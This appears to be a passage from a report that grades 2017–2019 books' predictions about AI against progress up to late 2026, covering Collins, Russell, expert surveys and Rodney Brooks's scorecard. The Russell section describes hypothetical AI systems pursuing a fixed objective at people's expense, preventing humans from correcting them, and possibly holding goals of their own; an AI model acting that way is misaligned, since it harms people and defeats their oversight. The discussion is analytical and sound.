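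In May 2026, 36 people took part, each acting as a judge and as the human player for somebody else. Each judge asked at least three questions and received one answer from a person and one from the model. Instead of writing a character for the model, the researchers gave it the same description of the game that the people received and had it write its own instructions. They added only that its answers should be about as long as the human ones. This partly answers the objection that the models in the San Diego tests passed only because researchers had told them how.

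Seventeen judges identified the person correctly, 16 chose the model and three were too unsure to count either way, so the prediction failed. But 36 games are too few to show that judges cannot do better than chance, and the result is compatible with judges identifying the person about two-thirds of the time.

The judges' reasons show how a more skilled panel might do better. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and one cited a missing comma and a word like "gonna". Judges who relied on such clues were wrong more often than right. Judges did somewhat better when they asked about memories, feelings and tastes, or tested for known weaknesses of language models.

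Segersven and Henttonen report that in an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, a model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Collins could fairly cite this result, because he thought an outsider could learn to talk about such things only by spending time with climbers. People also picked out the machines in a group conversation in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), but that result counts for less because the test was small and the machines wrote messages more than three times as long as people's.

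Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes friendly conversation with an ordinary person from aggressive probing by an expert, and argues that there is no single Turing test. Models have clearly passed the friendly kind. No published experiment appears to have put a leading model of late 2026 through hours of questioning by experts in a specialist field, so Collins's severe test remains undecided. His claim about fluency can be judged without that test, because a model is fluent in Finnish if people can talk to it in Finnish for an hour and not be able to tell that it is a machine.

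### Does reading count as living in a society?

On a plain reading of the book, the claim that fluency requires living in a society has therefore failed for written language. The models learned from text, without friends, colleagues or a childhood. There is little room for a softer interpretation, since Baum summarizes the book as saying that a machine that merely processed data about society, as deep learning does, would inevitably fall short.

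Collins's account in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) suggests another reading, because he says that language models come nearer to human socialisation than any earlier AI. They have absorbed the words of a huge number of people, and the human trainers who rank their answers act as substitute parents. Collins calls this training "retrospective socialisation" because it comes after the model has learned to write, whereas children learn what truth is while they learn to speak. He and Thorne describe the success of language models as partly a triumph for the sociology of knowledge.

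Language models do draw on society. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares them with writing, print and markets, because they give people access to what others have created and reorganise it. But a library's contents also come from society, and that doesn't make the library a member of it. Collins accepts that a language model is "born into a body of text" and not into a society.

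The softer reading also conflicts with the book's other claim. If text and human feedback are enough to embed a machine in society, then developers achieved this by enlarging and refining deep learning, which Collins said would not work. He had told Richards that a breakthrough was needed and would come from building social machines. He could call the transformer that breakthrough, but Google had published it the year before the book came out. If text and feedback are not enough, the models became fluent without being embedded. He can keep both claims only by insisting that they were always about full human intelligence rather than ordinary fluency.

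Collins and Thorne argue that models improve mainly because people write down more answers. They reject both the idea that the models are fully embedded and the idea that they reason better than before. Their evidence is a variant of a well-known game-show puzzle. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others contain goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Swapping wins the car two times in three. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. A contestant who wants a goat should keep the original box, which contains a goat two times in three.

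In April 2025 Collins and Thorne gave the new puzzle to 20 models, and all of them recommended swapping. The ten people whose replies they counted all considered that survivors might prefer the goat. The comparison is striking but small, and the models are now more than a year and a half old. Collins and Thorne also predicted that models would soon get the puzzle right, because people would discuss it online or developers would insert the answer. On their theory, either failure or success shows that models depend on human writing, so this puzzle can no longer count against the theory.

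In an older variant of the Monty Hall problem, the boxes have glass doors, so the contestant can see the car. ChatGPT got this wrong in 2023 and later got it right, which Collins and Thorne attribute to online discussion of the puzzle. Collins then tried a new variant with solid doors, in which each goat had left droppings as it entered its box, revealing where it was. He reports that ChatGPT coped "perfectly" and admits that how it did so is a puzzle. Probably no one had published this variant, so the result is evidence against the explanation that ChatGPT relied on online discussion.

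The theory can be tested if its supporters say in advance what the models lack. Segersven and Henttonen did this, predicting failure in Finnish, but they were wrong. Collins and Thorne suggest a harder case. Collins once asked gravitational-wave physicists about a competently written paper that challenged their method of detection. The physicists had decided to ignore it, for reasons such as its style, its obscure journal and an author they had never heard of. Few of those reasons appear in print. If physicists questioned a current model at length about which unorthodox papers deserved attention, and could not tell its answers from a colleague's, even a narrow version of the claim would be hard to defend.

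Collins has been fairly relaxed about being proved wrong. He thinks it is useful for critics to say that a machine will "never" do something without some ingredient, because everyone learns something if a machine then does it without that ingredient.

### The Surrender

Collins worried in 2018 that people would defer to incompetent machines, a danger he called the Surrender. *Computer says* (Timms, 2018), a review of the book, mentions an airline's computer that did not recognise "Harry" and "Harold" Collins as the same person. Baum adds Collins's complaint that customer service workers could be more helpful if they did not mindlessly follow a screen. Psychologists have studied this deference for years and call it automation bias. Baum criticises Collins for ignoring their research and for saying little about the Surrender despite putting it in the subtitle.

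Collins gave Richards two reasons for not fearing superintelligence. First, people do not know how they respond so sensitively to context, so they cannot build computers that would build even more sensitive ones. Second, a very clever machine need not want power. He thought the idea that clever machines would want it came from James Bond films, and suggested they might turn out like the monks of Tibet. People would provide the society the machines lived in, and the machines would become vicious only if people taught them to be.

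By 2024 Collins had shifted his emphasis from stupid machines to fluent ones. He argued that a system that is impressive most of the time but occasionally makes a devastating mistake is harder to resist than one that is obviously bad. He compared it with the British Post Office scandal, in which managers trusted faulty accounting software over the people who ran local branches. He also feared that people would gradually take their values from language models, or from the companies that control them. He found this more frightening than enslavement by superintelligent computers, because slaves know they are slaves and can revolt.

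## Russell, Human Compatible (2019): similar doubts about language, a warning about risk

Collins, like Mitchell, Wooldridge and Larson, thought that machines were far from mastering language and that people had little reason to fear superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed about language but was deeply worried about superintelligence. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) wrote that its arrival would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. He therefore underestimated what language models would do, as did the authors who dismissed catastrophe.

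### Four missing breakthroughs

Russell argued that reaching human-level AI was not a matter of buying "more data, and bigger computers". Faster machines would only give the wrong answer sooner. Even if the world's best AI researchers pooled their ideas and had unlimited resources, their system would fail, because it would not understand what was going on or what people wanted. He named four abilities that nobody yet knew how to build:

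- **Language and common sense:** understanding text well enough to learn from it
- **Cumulative learning:** using existing knowledge to form new concepts and theories, as scientists do
- **Discovering actions:** finding useful large steps, such as standing up, among millions of small movements
- **Managing mental activity:** choosing which thoughts are worth the time

Russell suspected that solving these problems might reveal a few more. In a getAbstract interview, *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he called reasoning and planning over long periods the most important gap.

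The list is a claim about what human-level AI requires. No system had the full range of human abilities by December 2026, so nothing has refuted the claim yet. The remark about data and computers is a claim about method, which we can test separately for each ability.

### Ann Ambulance and the roller-skate race

Russell joked that if a user told a phone assistant of the time, "Call me an ambulance!", it might promise to call the user "Ann Ambulance" from then on. Such assistants relied largely on canned replies, much as ELIZA had in the 1960s. A useful assistant that learned that the user's eight-year-old son was in hospital would know that the boy was not at home, that a broken arm seldom keeps a child in hospital for more than a day or two, and that his school would need to know.

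Russell expected assistants to improve quickly and to cost pennies a month. He thought engineers could give them the common sense they needed using existing methods for reasoning about probabilities, but only after a very large effort to model the events of daily life. He was right to expect much better assistants but wrong about where they would get their knowledge. Language models learned about daily events, such as school absences, from ordinary text, so engineers didn't have to build models of them.

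Russell was more pessimistic about reading. IBM's Watson could extract simple facts from clear sentences, but it could not combine many sources in a long chain of reasoning. His example of a task well beyond the systems of the time was to read every available document up to the end of 1973 and assess how the Watergate impeachment process against President Nixon would probably end. Nobody appears to have published a test of a current model on this task, and the result would be meaningless if the model's training data included Nixon's resignation. The closest evidence is from medicine, where o3 diagnosed most of the difficult cases in Microsoft's test.

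Russell also used a question from a science test for nine- and ten-year-olds, which asks whether gravel, sand, blacktop (tarmac) or grass would be the best surface for a roller-skate race. To answer it, a machine has to work out that people will be wearing the skates, that "surface" means what they skate on, and that "best" probably means smooth. Russell added that the answer might change if sadistic army trainers were planning the race.

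He mentioned Aristo, a project at the Allen Institute for AI that aimed to pass school science exams. In September 2019, weeks before the book came out, the institute announced that Aristo had correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on an exam for pupils about four years older. Much of the improvement came from language models that had learned to predict missing words. Multiple-choice questions are easier than open ones, but the result was an early sign that learning from text could supply the knowledge Russell wanted.

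### The spiral that language models avoided

Russell saw a circular problem, because reading requires knowledge and most knowledge comes from reading. A program could in theory learn a few facts from easy texts and use them to understand harder ones, but its mistakes multiplied in practice. Carnegie Mellon University's NELL program collected more than 120 million "beliefs" from the web between 2010 and 2018 but was confident in only 3% of them. People regularly had to remove errors such as its belief that Nepal is also known as the United States.

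Russell suspected that no single breakthrough would reverse this downward spiral. He recommended starting programs with a good deal of hand-coded knowledge and improving how they represent facts and handle uncertain meanings.

Language models avoided the problem in a way he did not describe. When NELL misread a sentence, it could store a false fact and use that fact to misread another sentence. In pre-training, the actual next word corrects a language model's bad guess even if the model has understood nothing, so the model can start with no knowledge and still improve.

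Russell also predicted that a machine with basic reading ability could, by lunchtime, read everything ever written. He assumed the ability would come before the reading, but GPT-3 and its successors acquired the ability by training on huge amounts of text. His claim about method has failed for everyday language and common sense, although models still make mistakes that limit their use where accuracy matters.

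### Concepts, actions and thoughts

Russell illustrated cumulative learning with the 2015 detection of gravitational waves by the physicists Collins had studied. They recognised the signal of two merging black holes because earlier scientists had developed concepts such as mass, force and electromagnetic waves. Russell thought no network could reach such a conclusion from humanity's raw observations without building up these layers of knowledge. A learner also needs knowledge to decide which facts matter. Baseball games, for example, affect traffic on San Francisco's Bay Bridge but not black holes.

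Russell noted that scientists learn from their predecessors' books and papers, and never have the original observations. Language models similarly start from concepts that people have already written down. The proofs of 2026 show that models can use these concepts to reach new results in mathematics. But a model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so it does not learn from years of work as a mathematician does unless it keeps notes or its developers retrain it. It is also unclear whether a model can invent concepts as fruitful as mass or the electron.

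Russell estimated that doing a PhD takes about a trillion small physical actions. In the getAbstract interview, he said that AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, while driving to work takes tens of millions of decisions about movement. People manage such tasks by planning in large steps, such as "drive to work", and filling in the details later.

According to the book, programs could already make complex plans if people supplied these large steps and specified how to break them down. Russell wanted a robot that would discover for itself that standing up was useful, without a trainer who rewarded it for raising its head. He also observed that human language and culture supply a library of large steps. Language models have learned much of that library from text, including steps like "write a test" and "find the bug". This probably helps explain their success at long software jobs. Text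 is less helpful for physical skills that people rarely describe in detail, such as lifting one strand of spaghetti from a pot with a fork.

Russell also used Go to illustrate the problem of managing thought. AlphaGo repeated one kind of calculation millions of times or more for each move. Russell guessed that Lee Sedol needed no more than a few thousand steps because he could divide the board into regions, set goals and rule out whole classes of moves. Reasoning models now do something similar in words when they try an approach, check it and abandon it. They learned this largely through reinforcement learning on chains of thought, so Russell was right that size alone would not be enough. People still manage some of this thinking, for instance by choosing a low or high reasoning setting.

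The grades below apply to his claim that more data and computing power would not supply these abilities.

| Ability | Position in late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Language and common sense | Models converse fluently and answer questions about new stories, though not always reliably. | Failed for everyday text |
| Cumulative learning | Models build on published mathematics but usually do not retain what they learn on a job. | Partly failed |
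| Discovering actions | Models plan with steps that people have already named. No system has shown a general ability to discover new physical ones. | Held so far |
| Managing mental activity | Models choose and revise their reasoning steps, mainly because of a new training method. | Held |

### "Say, eighty years"

Russell usually refused to predict when superintelligent AI would arrive. Earlier predictions had gone badly wrong. In 1960, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Russell also doubted that there would be a clear moment of arrival, because machines would surpass people in some areas long before others. The uneven abilities of current models fit this expectation well.

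His third reason was that nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come. In a speech on 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

At a World Economic Forum meeting in 2015, Russell said, "strictly off the record", that superintelligent AI would probably arrive in his children's lifetime, barring other catastrophes. Within two hours the *Daily Telegraph* had published his remarks with pictures of Terminator robots. In *Human Compatible* he put his estimate at "say, eighty years", later than most AI researchers, who expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. In a note he counted himself among those who thought superhuman AI was more than 25 years away, that is, after 2044. He also called success in the next few years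 "quite unlikely" in the opening chapter.

That short-term forecast has held. The longer ones have held so far, but most of the time they cover is still to come.

### After GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3 did not change Russell's mind about the method. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) noted that language systems processed thousands of times more text in a few days than any person has ever read, yet their understanding was "brittle and often parrot-like". He thought it "overly optimistic" to suggest that more data or computing power was all they needed. He predicted that in the coming decade AI would probably move away from end-to-end deep learning and back towards systems with separate, clearly defined parts based on logic and probability. He acknowledged that many researchers disagreed.

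That forecast runs until about 2032, but it has gone badly so far. Language models now use search engines and other programs, but they still rely mainly on a large neural network to understand a request. Russell's other forecast in the same essay did better. He wrote that search engines might come to answer questions after reading, and in a shallow sense understanding, almost everything people have written, and ChatGPT appeared later that year.

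By May 2023 Russell had partly changed his mind. In an interview with CNN (2023), he said he had been "mostly skeptical" of language models as a route to real intelligence. He now thought they were one piece of the puzzle, though nobody knew how it fitted with the others. He still suspected they might lack an internal model of the world, because they could make senseless chess moves once a game differed enough from those in their training data. In testimony to the US Senate that year, summarised in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he described progress as extremely rapid and said many researchers felt that artificial general intelligence was on the horizon.

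### Why the warning did not depend on a date

Russell warned that AI researchers "might succeed too well". He argued that the basic design of AI, which he called the standard model, was flawed. People give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. But people cannot state everything they care about, so the objective will leave something out. If the machine is more capable than they are, it may achieve the objective at their expense and prevent them from correcting it.

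This argument describes what would happen if machines became more capable than people, whether that takes ten years or a hundred. Scott Alexander points out in his Slate Star Codex review of the book that Russell did not assume a sudden leap in machine intelligence either.

When to start preparing for powerful AI depends partly on how long preparation will take. Russell compared the problem to an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to work on it, because nobody could know in advance how long a solution would take. He had reason to expect slow progress, since he wanted researchers to rebuild AI around machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore ask permission and let people switch them off. In 2023 he told CNN that, by some estimates, fewer than 100 people in the world were working on this. If powerful AI arrives earlier than he expected, there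 is less time to prepare.

Russell's main present-day example was social media algorithms, and it did not involve understanding language. He argued that these algorithms, which are designed to maximise clicks, learn to change people's preferences because people with extreme views are easier to predict. The evidence for this is disputed. Slate Star Codex cites one study that found that using social media did not increase support for right-wing populists, and others suggesting that YouTube's recommendations did not generally radicalise viewers. The example shows how a badly chosen objective could do harm, but it is weak evidence that one has already done so on the scale Russell described.

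The arrival date of superintelligence matters more when people compare its danger with others. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, agreed that a few researchers should study superintelligence but thought too many people were writing about it and too few about problems such as algorithmic injustice. Dihal also considered global warming and world war much more likely to ruin the lives of today's children. That objection is weaker if superintelligence is close.

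### Tegmark's Life 3.0

The physicist Max Tegmark also took the danger seriously in *Life 3.0* (2017), which Dihal describes as mostly about how a superintelligence might be horrible to people. Tegmark noted that machines still did badly on Winograd schemas. That was accurate at the time, but language models had largely solved the standard set by the end of 2019. He also reported that experts disagreed about whether superhuman AI would arrive in decades, in centuries or never. Almost any outcome would fit that range, so it is a fair summary of expert opinion but too broad to grade as a forecast.

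### Understanding people came early

Russell expected machines to take longer to understand people than to acquire most other abilities. He argued that a person can imagine how it feels when someone else hits their thumb with a hammer because human brains are much alike, whereas a machine would have to work it out almost from scratch, from human behaviour and research in psychology and neuroscience. But human behaviour includes writing, in which people constantly describe what they feel and want, and language models learned a great deal about people from it. Meanwhile, robots still could not do ordinary housework reliably, and models still struggled with long projects that call for judgment. Russell thought researchers would probably solve the core problems of robot dexterity within a decade, a forecast that runs until about 2029.

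This order of events matters for the best-known stories about dangerous AI. In one of Russell's examples, people ask a machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. In another, King Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, and then cannot eat. Russell told getAbstract that a better machine might ask Midas whether he really meant everything. A current chatbot can ask that question, because its training text contains enough evidence that people don't want golden food. A disaster caused simply by a machine misunderstanding what people mean is therefore less plausible than it seemed in 2019.

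But a machine could know what people want and still pursue something else, so Russell's argument does not require such a misunderstanding. Training teaches a language model about human wishes, but it may also give the model goals of its own. In 2023 Russell told CNN that nobody knew whether this had happened or what those goals might be.

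## Which claims failed, which held, and whether other forecasters did better

The table lists the main claims from the seven books in order of publication.

| Author | Claim | Kind | Grade | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl and Mackenzie | Observation alone cannot show what causes what. | Impossibility | Held | A mathematical proof, 2021 |
| Pearl and Mackenzie | Deep learning with only observational data and no causal model will never answer questions about interventions. | Method | Held as written | The same proof; language models also read about experiments |
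| Pearl and Mackenzie | A machine needs an explicit causal model to answer causal questions. | Requirement | Failed for short stories and problems that state the facts | GPT-5.5 got 94.7% of new test questions right, 2026 |
| Collins | Fluency requires living in a society. | Requirement | Failed for written language | Long conversations in Finnish, May 2026 |
| Marcus and Davis | No AI can reliably answer questions about a children's story. | Status | Held | GPT-3 still made such mistakes in 2020 |
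| Marcus and Davis | Deep learning cannot begin to tackle Winograd-type puzzles. | Status | Failed | GPT-2 scored 70.7%, February 2019 |
| Marcus and Davis | Robust machine reading is fairly distant. | Timing | Failed for short passages | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| Marcus and Davis | Deep learning will not solve reading. | Method | Failed for short passages | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| Mitchell | Machines cannot make humanlike analogies. | Status | Held in 2019, partly false now | GPT-5.4 solved at least 97% of puzzles in a shuffled alphabet, November 2026 |
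| Mitchell | Machines process words without grasping their meaning. | Status | Not decidable by performance | No test that both sides accept |
| Mitchell | Human-level AI is many decades away. | Timing | Held so far | No such system by December 2026 |
| Russell | More data and computing power will not supply language and common sense. | Method | Failed for everyday text | GPT-3 to GPT-4, 2020–2023 |
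| Russell | They will not teach a machine to manage its own thinking. | Method | Held | o1 needed a new training method, September 2024 |
| Russell | Superintelligent AI is unlikely within a few years. | Timing | Held | No such system by December 2026 |
| Wooldridge | Understanding stories and pictures is far from solved. | Timing (implied) | Failed for short stories and everyday scenes | GPT-4, March 2023; a test on film scenes, July 2023 |
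| Wooldridge | Larger networks will not be enough to translate Proust or explain a photograph. | Method | Partly failed | Models can explain everyday scenes, but human translations of novels were still better in 2024 |
| Wooldridge | Good live speech translation will arrive within a decade. | Timing | Held | Google and Apple products, 2025 |
| Larson | Machine learning cannot infer explanations, so it cannot lead to understanding. | Method | Failed for language and mathematics; held so far for general intelligence | o3's medical diagnoses, 2025; proofs of famous conjectures, 2026 |
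| Larson, in a reviewer's summary | Machines do no better than chance on Winograd schemas. | Status | Failed | A model scored 90.1%, November 2019 |

### What the failed claims had in common

Two of the four status claims that can be checked against performance were false when the books came out, even though status claims should be the safest kind because they only describe the present. Both concerned Winograd schemas. The best score on these rose from 57% to 90% in less than two years, and a book can easily take longer than that to write and print.

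Only two of the six method claims held. Pearl and Mackenzie limited theirs to systems with only observational data, and Russell was right that developers would need a new training method before models could manage their own reasoning. The subject of a claim predicts its grade better than the kind of claim does. Every method or requirement claim about everyday language failed, whatever theory the author offered in support. The claims about great literature and full general intelligence have survived so far.

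The authors had different theories, but most assumed that ordinary text could not supply the knowledge machines lacked. They expected that knowledge to come from databases of questions and answers, hand-written facts, experiments or living among people. They underestimated how much people write about pockets, restaurants, illnesses and each other.

Four of the seven books used mistakes by Google Translate as evidence. Most of those mistakes came from ignoring nearby words, a weakness of that product which later models largely overcame. Marcus and Davis thought machines could learn to read by other methods, and Larson allowed that somebody might discover how to program abduction, so neither book treated one program's errors as a permanent limit. Larson and Pearl argued mainly from theory, and their broader claims about language failed too. The mistranslations made the arguments more persuasive,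 but they were not the main reason the arguments were wrong.

The table gives little support to the idea that precise claims look worse than vague ones merely because they are easier to refute. The most precise claim is a theorem, and it held. Wooldridge's forecast about speech translation had a deadline, and it also held. The claims that escaped refutation by being vague mostly deserve little credit. "Many decades" cannot be proved wrong for many years, and "fairly distant" was almost useless to a reader in 2019.

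Marcus's later record also shows that a sceptic can be specific and right. By his own count in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct, though some such predictions are easy. For example, his first for 2026 was that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he doubted that many people would still publicly disagree.

### Four more books

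The seven books all contain testable claims about language, reasoning or common sense, the areas where AI improved fastest. Four other popular books help to check how much choosing books with such claims affects the result.

- In *The Master Algorithm* (2015), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos proposed that a single learning algorithm could derive all knowledge from data. He thought that finding it would require uniting five schools of machine learning, of which neural networks were only one. Language models support his confidence in learning from data. They count against the need for a union, at least for language, because they rely mainly on neural networks.
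- Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist, doubted in *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016) that human-level AI would be achieved in practice, even if it was possible in principle. This has held so far, but without a date it is hard to refute.
- In *Hello World* (2018), the mathematician Hannah Fry judged that AI was still a long way from the intelligence of a hedgehog. Nobody has agreed on a test for this. A language model can discuss hedgehogs at length but cannot find food in an unfamiliar garden.
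- The investor Kai-Fu Lee argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that AI would threaten much office work before manual work that requires dexterity in unpredictable places. This has held. Models complete long software jobs, while robots still cannot do ordinary housework reliably.

Of the four claims, only Domingos's about the five schools resembles the failures in the main table. Four claims are too few for a percentage, but they suggest that the seven books make popular AI writing look less accurate than it was. Authors who wrote about robots, jobs or general intelligence have had less chance to be proved wrong so far.

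### What machine-learning researchers expected

The book authors may have been no worse at forecasting than other experts of their time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) provides a baseline from before any of the seven books. It reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. For each of 32 tasks, Grace and colleagues asked at least 24 of them when AI would be able to do it, then combined the answers to find the year by which the group gave AI a 50% chance of doing the task.

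A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to. The February 2023 verdicts below come from *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023). Later verdicts are based on evidence from earlier in this report or, where marked "probably", on a rough judgment.

| Task | Median date in 2016 | When AI could do it |
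|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2023 | By February 2023 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | By February 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | After February 2023, probably by 2024 |
| Handle telephone banking as well as a person | 2024 | Not by February 2023; no clear test since |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, using the web | 2026 | By February 2023 |
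| Give good answers to questions that experts have not settled | 2026 | By February 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | After February 2023, probably within a year |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Not shown |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | By 2026 at the latest |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | Proofs in 2026; less clear for finding the theorems |

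The researchers did better than the book authors on everyday language. Their dates were mostly right or a few years too late. In 2016 they expected AI to give good answers to open-ended questions within ten years, while Marcus and Davis still called robust reading distant in 2019. The comparison is rough because nobody asked the researchers about understanding stories. The researchers also predicted only dates, so they had no chance to make the book authors' mistakes about methods.

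AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics were wrong by decades, and more recent evidence did not help them much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, after GPT-4 had come out. They expected AI to need 22 years to produce publishable theorems and 27 to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture three years later.

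Levermore also scored the 2016 forecasts as a whole. The researchers' answers implied that AI would manage about nine of the 32 tasks by February 2023, and Levermore counted ten. The totals were close because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Text and programming had advanced faster than expected, and games and robotics more slowly. For example, the researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but Levermore judged that none could by early 2023. Wooldridge made a similar mistake when he ranked driverless cars as an easier problem than reading stories.

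Levermore measured the forecasts by their Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers did only modestly better than that, scoring 0.21 in one version of the analysis and 0.19 in another. But when Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

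### How slowly the experts changed their minds

The same surveys asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents in 2016 gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that respondents to a late 2019 survey gave 2060 for a similar question. The date was still 2060 in the summer of 2022, two years after GPT-3, but fell to 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT.

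Forecasts for individual tasks also barely kept up with progress. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), the journal version of the 2023 survey, compared forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 results and found that 15 now had later expected dates. A reader commenting on Levermore's analysis complained that researchers in 2022 had put several tasks five years away, when ChatGPT could do them within months. So the book authors who saw GPT-3 and did not change their minds were fairly typical.

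The long-range dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, researchers who named a year for a 50% chance gave one 17 years away, while the answers of those who estimated the chance for given years implied one 34 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. A ten-year difference between two forecasts of human-level AI may therefore mean very little, even though an error of a few years in a forecast about translation is meaningful.

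The median date for the first general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved further, from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025 (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). Not everybody expects it so soon. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it by 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

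Shorter-term forecasts have a mixed record. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The spring 2026 panel expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks about 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability. METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts on tests related to AI research were mostly right.

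### Rodney Brooks's annual scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's AI laboratory, published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that some events would happen by a certain year and that others would happen no earlier than a certain year. The table gives five of his predictions about AI and robots.

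| Prediction | Brooks's date | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A widely accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023–2027 | Brooks counts language models, from 2023 |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns | In the laboratory no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Fluent, but Brooks says it still lacks lasting memory |
| A robot that can get around almost any American home | In the laboratory no earlier than 2026 | No demonstration, according to Brooks |
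| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Brooks has already marked this as correct |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. He is too generous in counting language models as the next big thing beyond deep learning. They are a doubtful example because they are a form of deep learning, and he admits he had no idea that they would be the next big thing. He is perhaps too strict about his prediction that good conversational agents would arrive in about 2023–2025, which roughly came true, apart from memory. None of the seven books came as close on conversation.

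Brooks's method also has a weakness, because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if something happens early, so a forecaster can succeed often by picking slow-moving fields. Brooks seems aware of this. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he calls his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic but expects to mark them as "not wrong". He deserves more credit for his robot predictions, because many companies were promising faster progress.

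Brooks's predictions are as hard to grade as anyone else's when they don't include dates. In his January 2025 scorecard, he wrote that AI was "not on the verge" of eliminating coding as a job or replacing scientists. AI now writes a great deal of code and proves major theorems, but programmers and scientists still have jobs, so both Brooks and his critics could claim to be right.

### Have the critics moved the goalposts?

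Critics of AI are often accused of moving the goalposts. They say that a machine would need real understanding to pass a test, but when a machine passes, they decide that the test never measured understanding. The history of the Winograd schemas fits this pattern. According to Benjamin Todd, Marcus's successive lists of questions that models cannot answer fit it too.

The critics reply that the old tests were poor proxies for the broader abilities they were meant to measure. A driver who memorises the eye chart can pass the test without being able to see the road. Something similar happened with the Winograd schemas, as RoBERTa scored above chance even on meaningless versions of them. Douglas Hofstadter foresaw the problem in 2011, years before any system did well on the schemas.

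Both sides can be right about different cases. A critic who rejects a test after a machine has passed it is improving the test, rather than moving the goalposts, if the critic does all of the following:

- admits that the original claim failed as printed
- shows, preferably by experiment, how a system can pass the old test without the ability
- names a new test before anyone runs it, and says which result would count against the critic's view

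Kocijan, Davis and colleagues declared the Winograd challenge defeated and suggested harder tests, such as answering questions about long documents and following new instructions. Models now routinely do both, so anyone who dismisses those tests as well needs new evidence. Lewis and Mitchell also had a good reason to replace the ordinary alphabet with shuffled ones in letter-string problems. GPT-5.4's scores have since resolved their objection for letter strings, but not for analogy in general.

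Collins and Thorne's puzzle about goats after an apocalypse did not meet the last condition, because they could explain either success or failure by what people had written. Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage meets it, because it has ten tasks and a deadline, but his claim that progress is due to "neurosymbolic" AI does not, because he doesn't say which successful system the term would exclude.

Brooks puts disputed successes in a category he calls "hemming and hawing". These are products that look like something he said would take longer but differ from what people had promised. His main example is Waymo's driverless taxis. Remote staff advise the cars when they are stuck, and gig workers come to shut doors that passengers leave open. His objection is legitimate because he identifies human work that a fully driverless service would not need. He has also changed a standard in a way that makes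 one of his own predictions easier to refute. He predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028, and now says he will count services with remote helpers.

Promoters also change what counts as success. Brooks points out that "flying car" used to mean a vehicle that could drive on roads and fly, but companies now use the name for electric aircraft that take off vertically and cannot drive.

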